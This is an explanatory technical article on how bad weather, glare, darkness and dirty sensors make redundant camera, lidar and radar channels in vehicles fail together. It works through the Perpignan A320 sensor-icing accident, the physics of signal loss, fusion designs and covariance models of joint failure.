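# Bad weather, poor light and dirty sensors as a shared cause of failure in machine perception

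## Redundant sensors and failures with a shared cause

Self-driving cars, delivery robots and the driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars use three main kinds of sensor: cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples, turn the data into a list of the cars, pedestrians and other objects nearby. Every sensor and every network sometimes misses something, so engineers usually fit several, in the hope that one will detect what another misses. But fog, glare, darkness, rain and dirt can weaken many of the sensors at once, and then the backup fails along with the part it backs up.

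### Channels, redundancy and independence

Redundancy means having more than one channel for the same job. A channel is a complete path from a sensor through its software to a detection, and it must be able to do the job alone. For example, a camera with its own pedestrian-detection network is a channel, but a lidar that only helps that network judge distances is not, because it cannot detect pedestrians without the camera.

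How much redundancy helps depends on how the failures of the channels relate to one another. Two failures are independent if the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, and in that case the probabilities multiply:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

If two channels each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. The misses are not independent when there is a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause makes two or more channels fail. Suppose that one pedestrian in ten thousand crosses the road in fog dense enough to blind both channels. The pair then misses at least one pedestrian in ten thousand, a hundred times the rate calculated for independent misses, and improving either channel's performance in clear weather does not reduce the misses in fog.

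A shared cause of failure is different from a coupling factor, which is reliability engineers' term for whatever exposes several channels to that cause. Fog, for example, is a cause that affects two cameras at once because both look through the same air. Two cameras behind one windscreen also share the glass, so a smear of dirt can blind both on a clear day. Designers cannot remove the fog, but they can choose the coupling factors. Mounting one of the cameras outside the cabin removes the shared windscreen but not the shared air. A radar in place of that camera would be in the same fog, but the fog would affect it much less because radio waves pass through fog droplets far more easily than light does. Engineers call this use of different kinds of sensors "modality diversity".

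### The Perpignan accident

The same pattern has killed people in a machine without a neural network. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 of XL Airways Germany crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people aboard. It was on a check flight before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. The A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on the fuselage that turn with the airflow to measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. Its computers use the readings to keep pilots from raising the nose so far that the wings stall and lose much of their lift.

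*Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011) describes the accident from inside the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the newly painted aircraft without covering the sensors. Water entered two of them and froze in cruise. Both vanes stuck, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees according to BEA findings reproduced by the aviation writer James Albright. Because the two vanes stopped at almost the same time and angle, the monitoring system did not warn the crew. Later, at about 4,000 feet, the crew deliberately slowed the aircraft to see the stall protections activate, but they never did. The third sensor still worked and set off the stall warning, but the captain lost control during the recovery.

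The BEA found that the blockage of two sensors at matching values disabled the protections and escaped the monitoring. It did not go as far as finding that the two blocked sensors outvoted the working one. The ice was not the only factor, since the BEA gave the cause as the crew's loss of control after an improvised demonstration. Airbus's manual places that check at 14,000 feet.

In 2014, a vote among three sensors went wrong on an Airbus A321 near Pamplona. Two sensors froze during the climb, and the flight computer discarded the correct third reading because the two frozen sensors gave similar readings, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 171411*. The angle at which the plane's protection system activates depends on speed. On that flight it was 4.2 degrees, and the frozen sensors reported 4.5, so the system pushed the nose down unnecessarily.

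At Perpignan, the cause was freezing water, and the coupling factors were a shared rinse and a shared design. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the accident, electric heating warms the outer vanes of these sensors but not the inside of their housings. A fourth sensor of the same type might well have frozen too. A US Department of Transportation rule for the A320 family requires flight-control software that better detects blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. Its stated purpose is to prevent false activations like the one at Pamplona.

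### How the sensors and the networks work

A camera's lens focuses light onto a chip with millions of light-sensitive elements. Each element sits under a colour filter and records only one colour, and a processor fills in the missing colours and balances the bright and dark parts of the picture. The camera emits no light and depends on light from the sun, street lamps or headlights bouncing off an object and reaching the lens. The object shows up only if it differs from its background in brightness or colour. Cameras capture the most detail of the three sensors, enough to read a road sign, but they don't measure distance directly, so software has to estimate it from geometry.

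A lidar emits its own light, so darkness makes little difference to it. The common type fires short pulses of infrared laser light and times the echoes. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres out and back, and the object is 30 metres away. Repeating the measurement in many directions produces a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the spots where the laser hit something. One pulse can return several echoes if part of the light hits something on the way, and many lidars let the user choose between the strongest echo and the last. In thickening fog, the last echo agrees better with the clear-weather point cloud, according to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021).

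Radar also works by echoes, using radio waves. Car radars typically transmit at 77 to 79 gigahertz, which makes the waves about 4 millimetres long. In the usual design the transmitter raises its frequency steadily, so an echo returns at a lower frequency than the one being sent, and the gap grows with distance. If the frequency climbs by 30 megahertz every microsecond, an object 50 metres away, whose echo takes a third of a microsecond, produces a gap of 10 megahertz. Movement also shifts the frequency, so the radar can measure speed directly. Radar lacks detail because a small antenna separates directions only coarsely, and it also picks up ghosts, such as waves that bounce off a second surface on the way back. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe radar as largely immune to poor light and highly resilient to bad weather.

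The raw sensor data contains no labels such as "pedestrian", so a neural network has to add them. The network consists of many layers of multiplications and additions, with millions of adjustable numbers. A training program adjusts these numbers until the output matches the objects that people have marked in thousands of recordings. For a camera, the input is the brightness of every pixel; for a lidar, software often sorts the points into the cells of a grid first. Early layers respond to small patterns such as edges, and later layers respond to larger combinations. The last layers output boxes, each with a position, a size, a class ("car", "pedestrian") and a score between 0 and 1 that serves as a measure of confidence. Software then drops every box that scores below a threshold, so the output contains no box both when the network misses a pedestrian and when the road is empty.

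### Fusion, and how researchers score detectors

Fusion means combining the data or the detections of several sensors into one picture of the surroundings. Designs differ mainly in how early they do this. For example, a pedestrian in dark clothes might be 40 metres ahead on a misty evening. She is a faint silhouette in the camera image, and a camera network working alone gives her a score of 0.3. The lidar gets a dozen points back from her, and its network gives her 0.4. Both scores are below the detection threshold of 0.5.

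Late fusion merges the networks' results after each has finished its own detection. If each network drops its weak boxes first, an object that scores low in every channel never reaches the merging step. The result is a joint miss, in which every channel fails to detect the same object at the same moment. If the networks pass on their scores instead, the merging software can treat them as probabilities. For example, if two networks give a person scores of 0.3 and 0.4, the chance that both are wrong is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so her combined score rises to 0.58 and her box is kept. But multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the networks err independently, and they don't when mist weakens both.

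Early fusion merges the raw data. Software might project the lidar points into the camera image, so that some pixels carry a distance as well as a colour. One network then processes the combined image, where the faint silhouette and the dozen points fall in the same place. Feature-level fusion merges the data at a stage between early and late fusion. Each sensor has its own first layers, which turn its data into a feature map, a grid of intermediate numbers often laid out as a view from above. Shared layers then convert the combined maps into boxes. Both designs can detect the pedestrian from two signals that are each too weak alone.

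Combining sensor data can reduce the number of independent channels. Late fusion of camera and lidar data keeps two channels if each sensor's network can detect pedestrians on its own. With early fusion, the two sensors form a single channel because both depend on one shared network to detect anything. If that network has learned to rely on the lidar, a bad lidar signal may degrade the result even when the camera sees well. Feature-level fusion can provide one channel or two, depending on whether the shared layers still detect objects when one input is degraded. In the worst case, one sensor becomes a single point of failure, meaning that its failure alone defeats the whole system despite any backups. Possenti and colleagues add that a fusion system can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it, so the car may drive on with less redundancy than its designers assumed.

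The usual score for a detector is mean average precision, or mAP. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by a set amount or lies within a set distance of it. Lowering the score threshold for reporting a box raises recall but usually lowers precision, and average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number for each class of object. Suppose a scene holds four pedestrians, and the network reports, in descending order of score, two correct boxes, a false one and another correct one. Its precision after each correct box is 1, 1 and 3/4, and the pedestrian it misses counts as 0, so the average precision is 0.69. The mAP is the mean over all classes, given here on a scale from 0 to 100. Benchmarks differ in how they calculate mAP, so scores from different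 benchmarks are not directly comparable.

Mean average precision (mAP) does not measure redundancy, because two detectors that both score 60 may miss the same objects or different ones. They can compensate for each other only if they miss different objects.

### When nothing is broken

The traditional terms of car safety do not describe weather well. ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. According to Possenti and colleagues, it defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail, an error as a discrepancy between a measured or computed value and the correct one, and a failure as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. ISO 26262 does not apply to aircraft, but the Perpignan accident follows the same chain. The fault was water in the housing, which a mechanic could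 have found, the error was a cruise reading in slow flight, and the failure was the loss of protection.

A camera in fog can fail to show a pedestrian even when its lens is clean and its chip and processor work as designed, because the fog removes too much contrast from the image. Anyone who inspects the camera the next morning will find nothing wrong with it.

A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers this case under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It deals with hazards that arise when a system works as built but still performs inadequately. An outside circumstance, such as fog, that exposes a weakness in a system with no broken parts is called a triggering condition. Perception researchers, including Possenti and colleagues, often use "fault" for both breakdowns and these performance problems. Possenti and colleagues' classification still assigns hardware, calibration and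 software problems to ISO 26262 and environmental interference to ISO 21448. The two kinds of problem can also combine. A lidar whose laser has lost power with age may work well enough on a clear day but miss a pedestrian in light fog whom a new lidar would have detected.

Under ISO 26262, a failure must result from a fault, so a working camera that misses an object in fog has not failed. Anyone relying on a backup sensor needs a broader definition, in which a channel fails whenever it does not deliver the detection, even if nothing is broken. By that definition, a car with no defects can have a common-cause failure.

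Several kinds of evidence bear on how often redundant sensors fail from a shared cause, and how badly. Optics and probability theory explain why shared weather can make several channels fail together, but they do not include measurements of actual cars. Researchers have tested sensors in fog chambers, under rain rigs and in real storms, which shows more about the signal than about how a whole vehicle would respond to it. Others add artificial fog or rain to recorded driving data and run networks on the result. These tests, called corruption benchmarks, are easy to repeat, but their value depends on how realistic the artificial weather is. In fusion experiments, researchers degrade one input and record what the system can still detect with the others. Track tests and crash statistics cover production cars, but mostly do not show why a car missed a pedestrian. Accident investigations do examine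 the causes, but only for a few cases that were not randomly sampled. Standards record what engineers have agreed to require of one another.

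## How fog, rain, glare, darkness and dirt weaken each sensor's signal

A sensor detects an object by the difference between the object's signal and everything else that reaches the detector. Bad conditions shrink that difference by removing part of the object's signal or by adding light and echoes from elsewhere. Fog does both, and its effect is simple enough to calculate.

### Fog

Fog consists of tiny water droplets, and each one deflects the light that hits it. Some of the light travelling from a pedestrian towards a camera therefore never arrives. Meanwhile, droplets between her and the camera deflect daylight into the lens, which lays a grey veil over the picture. In uniform fog, an object at distance r appears with the brightness

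L(r) = L₀ × exp(−σr) + S × (1 − exp(−σr))

Here L₀ is the object's brightness up close, S is the brightness of the sky at the horizon, and σ, the extinction coefficient, is how quickly the fog removes light. The first term is the light that gets through, and the second is the veil. Subtracting S from both sides shows that the contrast between the object and the sky shrinks by the factor exp(−σr).

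Visibility, V, is the distance at which the contrast of a dark object against the sky falls to 2%. Since exp(−3.912) is 0.02, V = 3.912/σ, where σ is the extinction coefficient. This is called the Koschmieder relation.

In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, σ is 0.039 per metre. A dark object 50 metres away keeps about 14% of its contrast, and one 100 metres away keeps 2%. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the fog multiplies the strength of an echo from distance r by exp(−2σr). The echo from 50 metres is about 2% as strong as it would be in clear air, and the echo from 100 metres is 0.04% as strong.

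Small errors in σ have large effects on these results. ITU's *Prediction methods required for the design of terrestrial free-space optical links* (2025), a guideline for laser links from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives an uncertainty of 5 to 20% for converting an instrument's visibility reading into a loss of light. The lidar echo from 50 metres is 0.9% of its clear-air strength if σ is 20% higher than in the example, and 4.4% if σ is 20% lower.

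Most weather instruments use a 5% contrast threshold to measure visibility. For the same fog, the 2% threshold gives a distance 1.31 times as long. A reading of 100 metres at the 5% threshold therefore means thinner fog than in the example. In this thinner fog, an object 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast, and its lidar echo keeps 5% of its strength.

Visibility describes how a dark object looks against the sky, whereas a lidar's range depends on the laser's power, how much light the object reflects, and how weak an echo the detector can pick out. Possenti and colleagues use visibility as a cut-off for lidar points in their fault-simulation software, but they caution that it only sets the severity of the simulated fog and does not model the detection range.

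Suppose a lidar can just detect a pedestrian in dark clothes at 200 metres in clear air, where the echo weakens with the square of the distance. In the 100-metre fog, the same lidar detects her only up to 41 metres. It can detect a reflective road sign, which returns 100 times as much light, up to 82 metres. Making the laser 100 times as strong would also extend the range for the pedestrian to 82 metres, but in clear air it would extend the range tenfold. Extra power adds less range in this fog because the fog removes 7.5% of the remaining echo with every extra metre of distance.

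Changing a lidar's wavelength does not help much in heavy fog either. Car lidars work in the near infrared, mostly at about 0.9 or 1.55 micrometres, which gets through haze better than visible light. At a visibility of 2 kilometres, the ITU formula gives a loss of 8.5 decibels (dB) per kilometre for green light and 4.3 dB for a 1.55-micrometre laser. A loss of 3 dB leaves about half the power, and a loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth. But at visibilities below 500 metres, the formula gives the same loss for all wavelengths between 0.4 and 1.55 micrometres, because the droplets in heavy fog are larger than the waves. In fog with 100-metre visibility, that loss is 170 dB per kilometre for both ordinary cameras and lidars. At 10.6 micrometres, in the range that thermal cameras use, it is still about 106 dB per kilometre.

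Droplets also send part of each laser pulse straight back to the lidar (backscatter). These false echoes are strongest from the first few metres, where the pulse has not yet weakened. A lidar that reports only the strongest echo in each direction may report the fog instead of the pedestrian behind it. The point cloud then has false points close to the car and missing points farther away. According to *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022), bad weather also makes the lidar's distance measurements less accurate.

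Fog has little effect on radar. Thick fog with a visibility of about 50 metres contains roughly half a gram of liquid water per cubic metre, according to ITU's *Attenuation due to clouds and fog* (2023), whose formulas give a loss of 1.6 dB per kilometre at 77 gigahertz and 10 °C. In such fog, a radar echo from an object 100 metres away has 93% of the strength it would have in clear air, while a lidar echo has about one six-millionth. The droplets are usually less than a tenth of a millimetre across, far smaller than the radar's 4-millimetre waves, so they scatter very little of the signal.

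### Rain and snow

Raindrops, with radii of 0.1 to 4 millimetres, are much larger than fog droplets. A given amount of water blocks less light as a few large drops than as many small ones, so people can usually see farther in rain than in fog. The ITU guideline gives 0.5 to 10 kilometres as the typical visibility in rain, which corresponds to a loss of 34 to 1.7 dB per kilometre for light. At those rates, a lidar echo from 100 metres keeps 21% to 92% of its strength.

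Rain weakens radar more than fog does, because raindrops are about as large as the radar's waves. ITU's *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005) calculates the loss as

γ = k × R^α

where γ is the loss in dB per kilometre, R is the rain rate in millimetres per hour, and k and α depend on the frequency and on the direction in which the waves oscillate. At 77 gigahertz, k is 1.132 and α is 0.718 for horizontal waves, and the values for vertical waves are almost the same. Heavy rain of 25 millimetres per hour therefore costs about 11 dB per kilometre. The echo from an object 100 metres away covers 200 metres in the rain, so it loses 2.3 dB and keeps 59% of its strength.

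A loss of that size hardly shortens the radar's range, because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance even in dry air. A radar that can just detect a pedestrian at 100 metres in dry weather can detect her at up to 89 metres in heavy rain and 76 metres in a cloudburst of 100 millimetres per hour. These figures leave out the echoes from the raindrops themselves. In simulations that Zhang and colleagues review, these echoes mattered most for objects that reflect little, such as pedestrians.

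Zhang and colleagues compare a signal loss of about 10 dB per kilometre for radar in heavy rain with 35 dB per kilometre for lidar. The lidar figure corresponds to a visibility of half a kilometre, the worst that the ITU guideline lists as typical for rain. In lighter rain, where visibility is several kilometres, the air between the car and the object weakens the lidar signal very little.

Water on the sensor often does more harm than water in the air. A drop on a camera's lens or on the windscreen in front of it bends the light and smears part of the picture, and Zhang and colleagues say that a single drop can incapacitate a camera. They also cite a study in which small drops on a lidar's window removed up to half of the signal, and a drop half as wide as the opening removed a quarter. Losing half the signal shortens a lidar's range in clear air by 29%. Cars ahead also throw up spray, which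 forms a local fog of fine drops for as long as the road is wet, even after the rain has stopped. Dense clusters of raindrops can also reflect enough laser light to look like an obstacle.

Rain can leave a film of water on the plastic cover in front of a radar. Water strongly absorbs radio waves at 77 gigahertz, with a loss of about 27 dB per millimetre calculated from the ITU formulas for its electrical properties. A film a tenth of a millimetre thick would absorb 5.3 dB over both directions, leaving 29% of the echo, and would also reflect some of the waves before they left the car. By this calculation, a thin film weakens the signal more than 100 metres of heavy rain does. The loss on a real cover depends on its shape and coating, since water may run off or collect in separate drops.

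Snow affects the sensors in much the same way, but flakes are large enough for a lidar to detect them as solid objects. Zhang and colleagues estimate that radar loses about 6 dB per kilometre in heavy snowfall, when visibility is below 100 metres and light loses more than 170 dB. Wet snow weakens the radar signal more because it contains liquid water. Cars also stir up snow from the road, and in Nordic winter tests this left holes in the point cloud in front of and behind the test car.

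### Glare

Each element of a camera chip collects electric charge when light hits it, and it can hold only a limited amount. Once it is full, or saturated, it outputs plain white however much more light arrives. A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest things it can record in one picture. When a low sun shines into the lens, a short exposure keeps the sky from saturating but leaves a pedestrian in the shade almost black, while a long exposure shows the pedestrian but turns much of the picture white. Many cameras combine several exposures to extend the dynamic range, which also helps at the entrance and exit of a tunnel.

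Saturation affects only the bright part of the picture, but stray light can reduce contrast in the rest. Some of the sunlight that enters a lens bounces between its glass surfaces and spreads across the chip. If a pedestrian has a brightness of 50 units against a background of 100, she is 50% darker than the background. If stray light adds 400 units everywhere, she has 450 against 500 and is only 10% darker. Dust and scratches on the glass add to the stray light, so a lens that is clean enough on a cloudy day may not be clean enough at sunset.

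Glare can come from reflections as well as directly from the sun. Wet roads reflect headlights, and a windscreen can reflect the car's interior into a camera mounted behind it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a camera does not measure depth, so it cannot use depth to tell such a reflection from a real object. Glare does not affect radar, but strong sunlight disturbs lidar because it contains infrared light of the same wavelengths as the laser. In extreme cases, the lidar point cloud has a gap around the light source.

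### Darkness

At night, a camera collects too little light for a clear image. Light arrives as separate particles called photons, and the number each pixel collects varies by chance, typically by the square root of the average. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons on average in daylight, this variation, called noise, is about 100 photons, or 1%. If it collects only 100 at night, the noise is about 10, or 10%. A pedestrian who is 10% darker than the road is therefore easy to pick out in daylight, when the difference is ten times the noise, but hard to pick out at night, when the difference is no larger than the noise.

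A longer exposure lets a camera collect more photons, but it blurs anything that moves across the picture. If the car turns at 20 degrees per second during a 30-millisecond exposure, the picture shifts by 0.6 degrees, which is 18 pixels for a camera with 30 pixels per degree. A person half a metre wide and 50 metres away covers 17 pixels, so the blur is about as wide as the person. Amplifying the signal instead of lengthening the exposure also amplifies the noise.

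Headlights help most at close range because the light that reaches a pedestrian falls with the square of her distance from the car. She gets a quarter as much light at 80 metres as at 40. Light from headlights, like light from lidar, also has to travel through fog to the pedestrian and back, and the droplets return a good part of it as glare. At 50 metres in the 100-metre fog, a camera that relies on headlights receives about 2% of the light it would receive from a pedestrian at the same distance in clear air.

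Darkness does not weaken lidar or radar signals, and lidar even works slightly better at night because there is no sunlight to add noise.

### Dirt, ice and condensation

Dirt on a lens is too close to be in focus, so a small splash of mud appears as a dark blur over many pixels. A thin film of dust or grease scatters light and reduces the contrast of the whole picture. Ice can be worse, since snow that melts on the glass may freeze again into an opaque crust. Condensation forms when the glass is colder than the dew point of the air, which can happen even on a clear night.

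A lidar's light passes through the dirt on its window twice, so a layer that lets half the light through leaves a quarter of the echo. In a test that Zhang and colleagues cite, an almost even layer of dust shortened a lidar's maximum range by 75%. In clear air, this means the lidar lost 15/16 of its signal, because an object at a quarter of the distance returns 16 times as much light. The dust must have blocked about three quarters of the light on each pass. Dirt on only part of the window may give the lidar a blind sector while the rest of the point cloud looks normal.

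Mud, slush and ice also weaken radar, but dry dust has little effect because it is thin and contains little water. Possenti and colleagues note that snow and ice on the radar's cover can also detune the antenna, so it no longer works well at its intended frequency. When snow on the cover melts, the film of water absorbs far more of the signal than dry snow does.

### Which causes strike every camera at once

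Some of these causes are in the air, some are in the scene, and some are on the sensor itself. Fog, falling rain and falling snow are in the air, so they degrade the image from every camera on the car, although patchy fog may be thicker on one side. They also weaken an infrared lidar's light.

Darkness and glare come from the surroundings, so they can affect several cameras at once. Darkness affects every camera, except where street lamps or headlights light part of the scene. Glare affects only the cameras that face the light, so a side camera may work normally while the sun dazzles the front one. But a car's backup for its forward camera is often another forward camera, and a low sun ahead dazzles both.

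Drops, dirt, ice and condensation on the sensor can affect one camera alone, or both cameras behind a shared windscreen. Spray from a salted road can coat every sensor at the front of the car within minutes. Wipers, heaters and washers help against these causes but not against fog in the air.

### Why a network can fail before the signal is gone

A weakened signal can still be usable. Suppose a camera records brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, and a pedestrian in a dark coat differs from the sky behind her by 200 steps on a clear day. At 50 metres in the 100-metre fog, the difference falls to 28 steps, which is usually still well above the camera's noise. Software could stretch those 28 steps back to 200, but it would also amplify the noise sevenfold. At 100 metres, the difference is only 4 steps, and the noise may hide her completely.

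A network can miss the pedestrian at 50 metres even though she is still in the picture. Most of its training examples show people with crisp outlines, so a pale silhouette produces much weaker responses in the early layers, and the final score may fall below the threshold. Bad weather is also rare in recordings. Precipitation falls about 11% of the time on average worldwide, according to Zhang and colleagues, and operators often keep their vehicles off the road in the worst of it, so those vehicles don't record it. The driverless Mcity shuttle at the University of Michigan, for example, stopped running whenever its windscreen wipers had to work continuously.

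Delecki and colleagues used a search program to find small disturbances that would make a lidar perception system fail on recordings made in clear weather. In one case, the program removed 15 points from the front of a car in the point cloud. The network still detected the car but got its direction wrong by almost 180 degrees, and the motion-prediction software then predicted that it would drive the opposite way. The program chose those points because removing them caused an error, and fog might not remove the same ones, so the example does not show how often such errors occur on the road.

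Training on foggy, dark and rainy recordings can help a network use weak signals, but not once the difference between the object and its background is smaller than the noise, because the network then has nothing left to detect.

The table below gives Zhang and colleagues' ratings of how much each condition affects each sensor, from 0 for a negligible influence to 5 for one that causes false or failed detections. The ratings are better for ranking conditions than for predicting error rates, because a 3 can mean either errors up to 30% of the time or noise in up to 30% of the lidar points or pixels. The 2 for radar in dense mist is hard to reconcile with the ITU formulas, which predict almost no loss there, but the category includes smoke. Their survey does not rate darkness.

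| Condition | Where the cause lies | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, visibility below 500 m | Air | Loses contrast as exp(−σr), grey veil (4) | Echo weakens as exp(−2σr), false points near the car (4) | Almost no loss (0) |
| Dense mist or smoke, visibility below 100 m | Air | Blind beyond a short distance (5) | Blind beyond a short distance, strong backscatter (5) | Little loss (2) |
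| Heavy rain, above 25 mm per hour | Air and sensor surface | Less contrast, drops on the lens (4) | Weaker echoes, false points, wet window (3) | About 11 dB per km, water film on the cover (1) |
| Snow | Air and sensor surface | Hidden edges and lane markings, ice on the lens (2 to 3) | False points, holes in the point cloud (5) | Some loss, more in wet snow (2) |
| Strong light | Scene | Saturation, stray light, reflections (5) | Noise, gap around the light source (2) | No effect (0) |
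| Darkness | Scene | Noise, motion blur (not rated) | No loss (not rated) | No loss (not rated) |
| Dirt on the sensor | Sensor surface | Blurred or blocked areas, less contrast (5) | Shorter range, blind sectors (3) | Loss from mud and slush (2) |

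## Why channels that share the weather do not fail independently

A channel's miss rate is the share of real objects it fails to detect. Two cameras may each have a low miss rate over a year of driving, but if most of their misses happen on the same few foggy mornings, multiplying the two yearly averages greatly underestimates how often both miss the same object.

### The covariance formula

Let w be the condition in which a car meets a pedestrian, such as clear daylight or fog, and let θA(w) and θB(w) be the miss rates of channels A and B in that condition. The overall miss rates are pA = E[θA] and pB = E[θB], where E is the average over all conditions, weighted by how often each occurs.

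Assume, in the designer's favour, that the channels are independent within each condition. In fog, for example, both miss a pedestrian with probability θA(fog) × θB(fog). The overall probability of a joint miss is the average of these products:

P(both miss) = E[θA × θB] = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is the average of the product of the two miss rates minus the product of their averages. It is positive if the two miss rates tend to rise in the same conditions, and negative if one tends to rise where the other falls. It is zero if either miss rate is the same in all conditions, or if the positive and negative contributions happen to cancel. Multiplying pA by pB gives the correct probability that both channels miss only when the covariance is zero.

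In the formula, the channels are dependent overall, even though they are independent in each condition and neither affects the other. If camera A has just missed someone, the car is probably in fog, and in fog camera B is likely to miss that person too.

### Two cameras, then a camera and a radar

Suppose a car meets 1% of its pedestrians in fog and the rest in clear air. Each of its two camera channels misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in clear air and one in 10 in fog. These rates are invented, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. The average miss rate of each camera is

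p = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0011

If the misses were independent, both cameras would miss 0.0011², or about 1.2 pedestrians in a million. The true figure is

0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001

or 100 in a million, which is 83 times as many. Nearly all of these joint misses happen in fog. So do 91% of each camera's own misses, which is why the second camera also misses about 9% of the pedestrians that the first one misses, instead of the 0.11% that its average suggests.

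Halving both miss rates in fog would reduce the 100 joint misses to 25. Adding a third camera of the same kind instead would reduce them to 10, whereas a calculation that assumes the three cameras fail independently gives about one in a billion.

If one of the two cameras is replaced with a radar channel that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in any weather, the pair misses only 1.1 pedestrians in a million. In clear air, the radar misses ten times as many pedestrians as the camera it replaces. But its miss rate doesn't change with the weather, so its covariance with the other camera's miss rate is zero.

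This result depends heavily on the radar staying as good in fog as in clear air. Suppose that water collects on the radar's cover in the foggy 1% of encounters and raises its miss rate there to 0.02. Its average miss rate rises only from 0.0010 to 0.0012, but the pair now misses 20 pedestrians in a million, 18 times as many as before.

The assumption that the cameras fail independently within fog is probably too optimistic as well. Fog varies in density, and pedestrians wear different coats. Suppose half of the foggy encounters happen in thin fog, where each camera misses 1% of pedestrians, and half in thick fog, where each misses 19%. The average in fog is still 10%, but the two cameras now jointly miss 181 pedestrians in a million instead of 100. Variation within a condition adds further covariance whenever the same cases are harder for both channels.

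### Where the formula comes from

The mathematics comes from research on software. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, studied systems in which several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote decides the output. Instead of weather, they had the inputs to the program. Their θ(x) is the proportion of all the versions that programmers might write which fail on input x. If two versions are drawn at random from that population, the probability that both fail on the same input is

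P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The variance, Var, is the covariance of a quantity with itself, and it is zero only if θ does not vary. Separately written programs therefore fail independently only if all inputs, except those that practically never occur, are equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee stressed that "independent" in their model describes how the versions are chosen, not how they fail.

They also worked out the failure rate of a majority vote. With three versions, the vote fails on an input with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, which is smaller than θ when θ is below one half and larger when θ is above it. If fog is so dense that each of three similar cameras misses 80% of pedestrians, the vote misses about 90%.

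Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods. Each method has its own θ, so the variance becomes a covariance. They showed that using diverse methods lowers the probability that several versions fail together. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a later paper in the same line of research, a negative covariance would make a system more reliable than independence would, but is unlikely for software.

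Two sensors could conceivably miss the same pedestrian less often than they would if they failed independently. Suppose a camera misses 10% of pedestrians in fog, a radar misses 10% of those next to metal barriers, and each misses one in 10,000 otherwise. Suppose also that fog and barriers are each present in 1% of encounters. If fog and barriers never occurred together, both sensors would miss the same pedestrian in 0.2 of every million encounters, about a sixth of the rate for independent failures. If they occurred together as often as chance predicts, the covariance between the sensors' misses would be zero. The gain requires fog to be rarer near barriers than elsewhere, but fog is no rarer there.

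Eckhardt and Lee averaged over all the programs that might have been written, so their result does not determine how one particular pair of programs behaves. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reported clear evidence that diversity helps, but no agreement on how much, and great difficulty in evaluating any particular system. In the weather formula, by contrast, θA and θB are the miss rates of the two channels installed in the car, and the average is over conditions only. The formula therefore applies to that car, as long as someone can find out the miss rates in each condition.

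### The case for multiplying failure rates

Designers have a strong reason to want independence, because without it they could hardly prove that a car is safe. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, aimed for less than one fatal accident caused by the car per billion hours of driving. Testing that directly would take more than a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles, and they argued that a change to the driving software would mean starting the test again.

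Their way out is to build three channels that rely on different technologies and let the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous. They did not claim that the channels are perfectly independent. They assumed something weaker, which they called one-sided c-approximate independence:

P(A and B) ≤ c × P(A) × P(B)

The constant c is the largest factor by which the probability of a joint error may exceed its value for independent channels. Suppose each channel reports a dangerous situation as safe (a miss) with probability at most p per hour. The vote can miss only if at least two channels miss, and there are three possible pairs, so the vote misses with probability at most 3cp² per hour. The same bound holds for ghosts, where a channel reports danger that is not there, and the total probability of failure is therefore at most 6cp² per hour.

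If c is 1, a target of one mistake in a billion hours allows each channel one mistake of each kind in about 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could therefore say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough. The calculation is correct, but its result depends on the value of c.

In the example with two cameras, the true joint miss rate is 83 times what it would be if the cameras failed independently. Call this ratio c. Each channel could then make only one mistake of each kind in about 700,000 hours. That is nine times as strict as the requirement for independent channels, but still far short of a billion hours. If c were a known constant of this size, the argument would still hold.

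But c changes with the weather and with the quality of the channels. If all misses happened in fog, c would be 1 divided by the share of encounters in fog, so 100 for fog that covers 1% of encounters and 10,000 for a condition that covers 0.01%. Fixing mistakes in clear air also raises c, because a larger share of the remaining mistakes then happens in fog. Engineers therefore cannot rely on a value of c measured on an early version of the system when they assess a later one.

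Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that radar works well in bad weather and errs mainly because of irrelevant metal objects, which do not affect a camera. The physics supports this argument for fog. Independence is harder to defend for camera and lidar, since fog, heavy rain and snow affect both. They argued that the two sensors make different types of error, because the camera may miss an object, whereas the lidar may detect a ghost when particles in the air reflect its light. Since the bound treats misses and ghosts separately, they concluded that approximate independence is still likely to hold.

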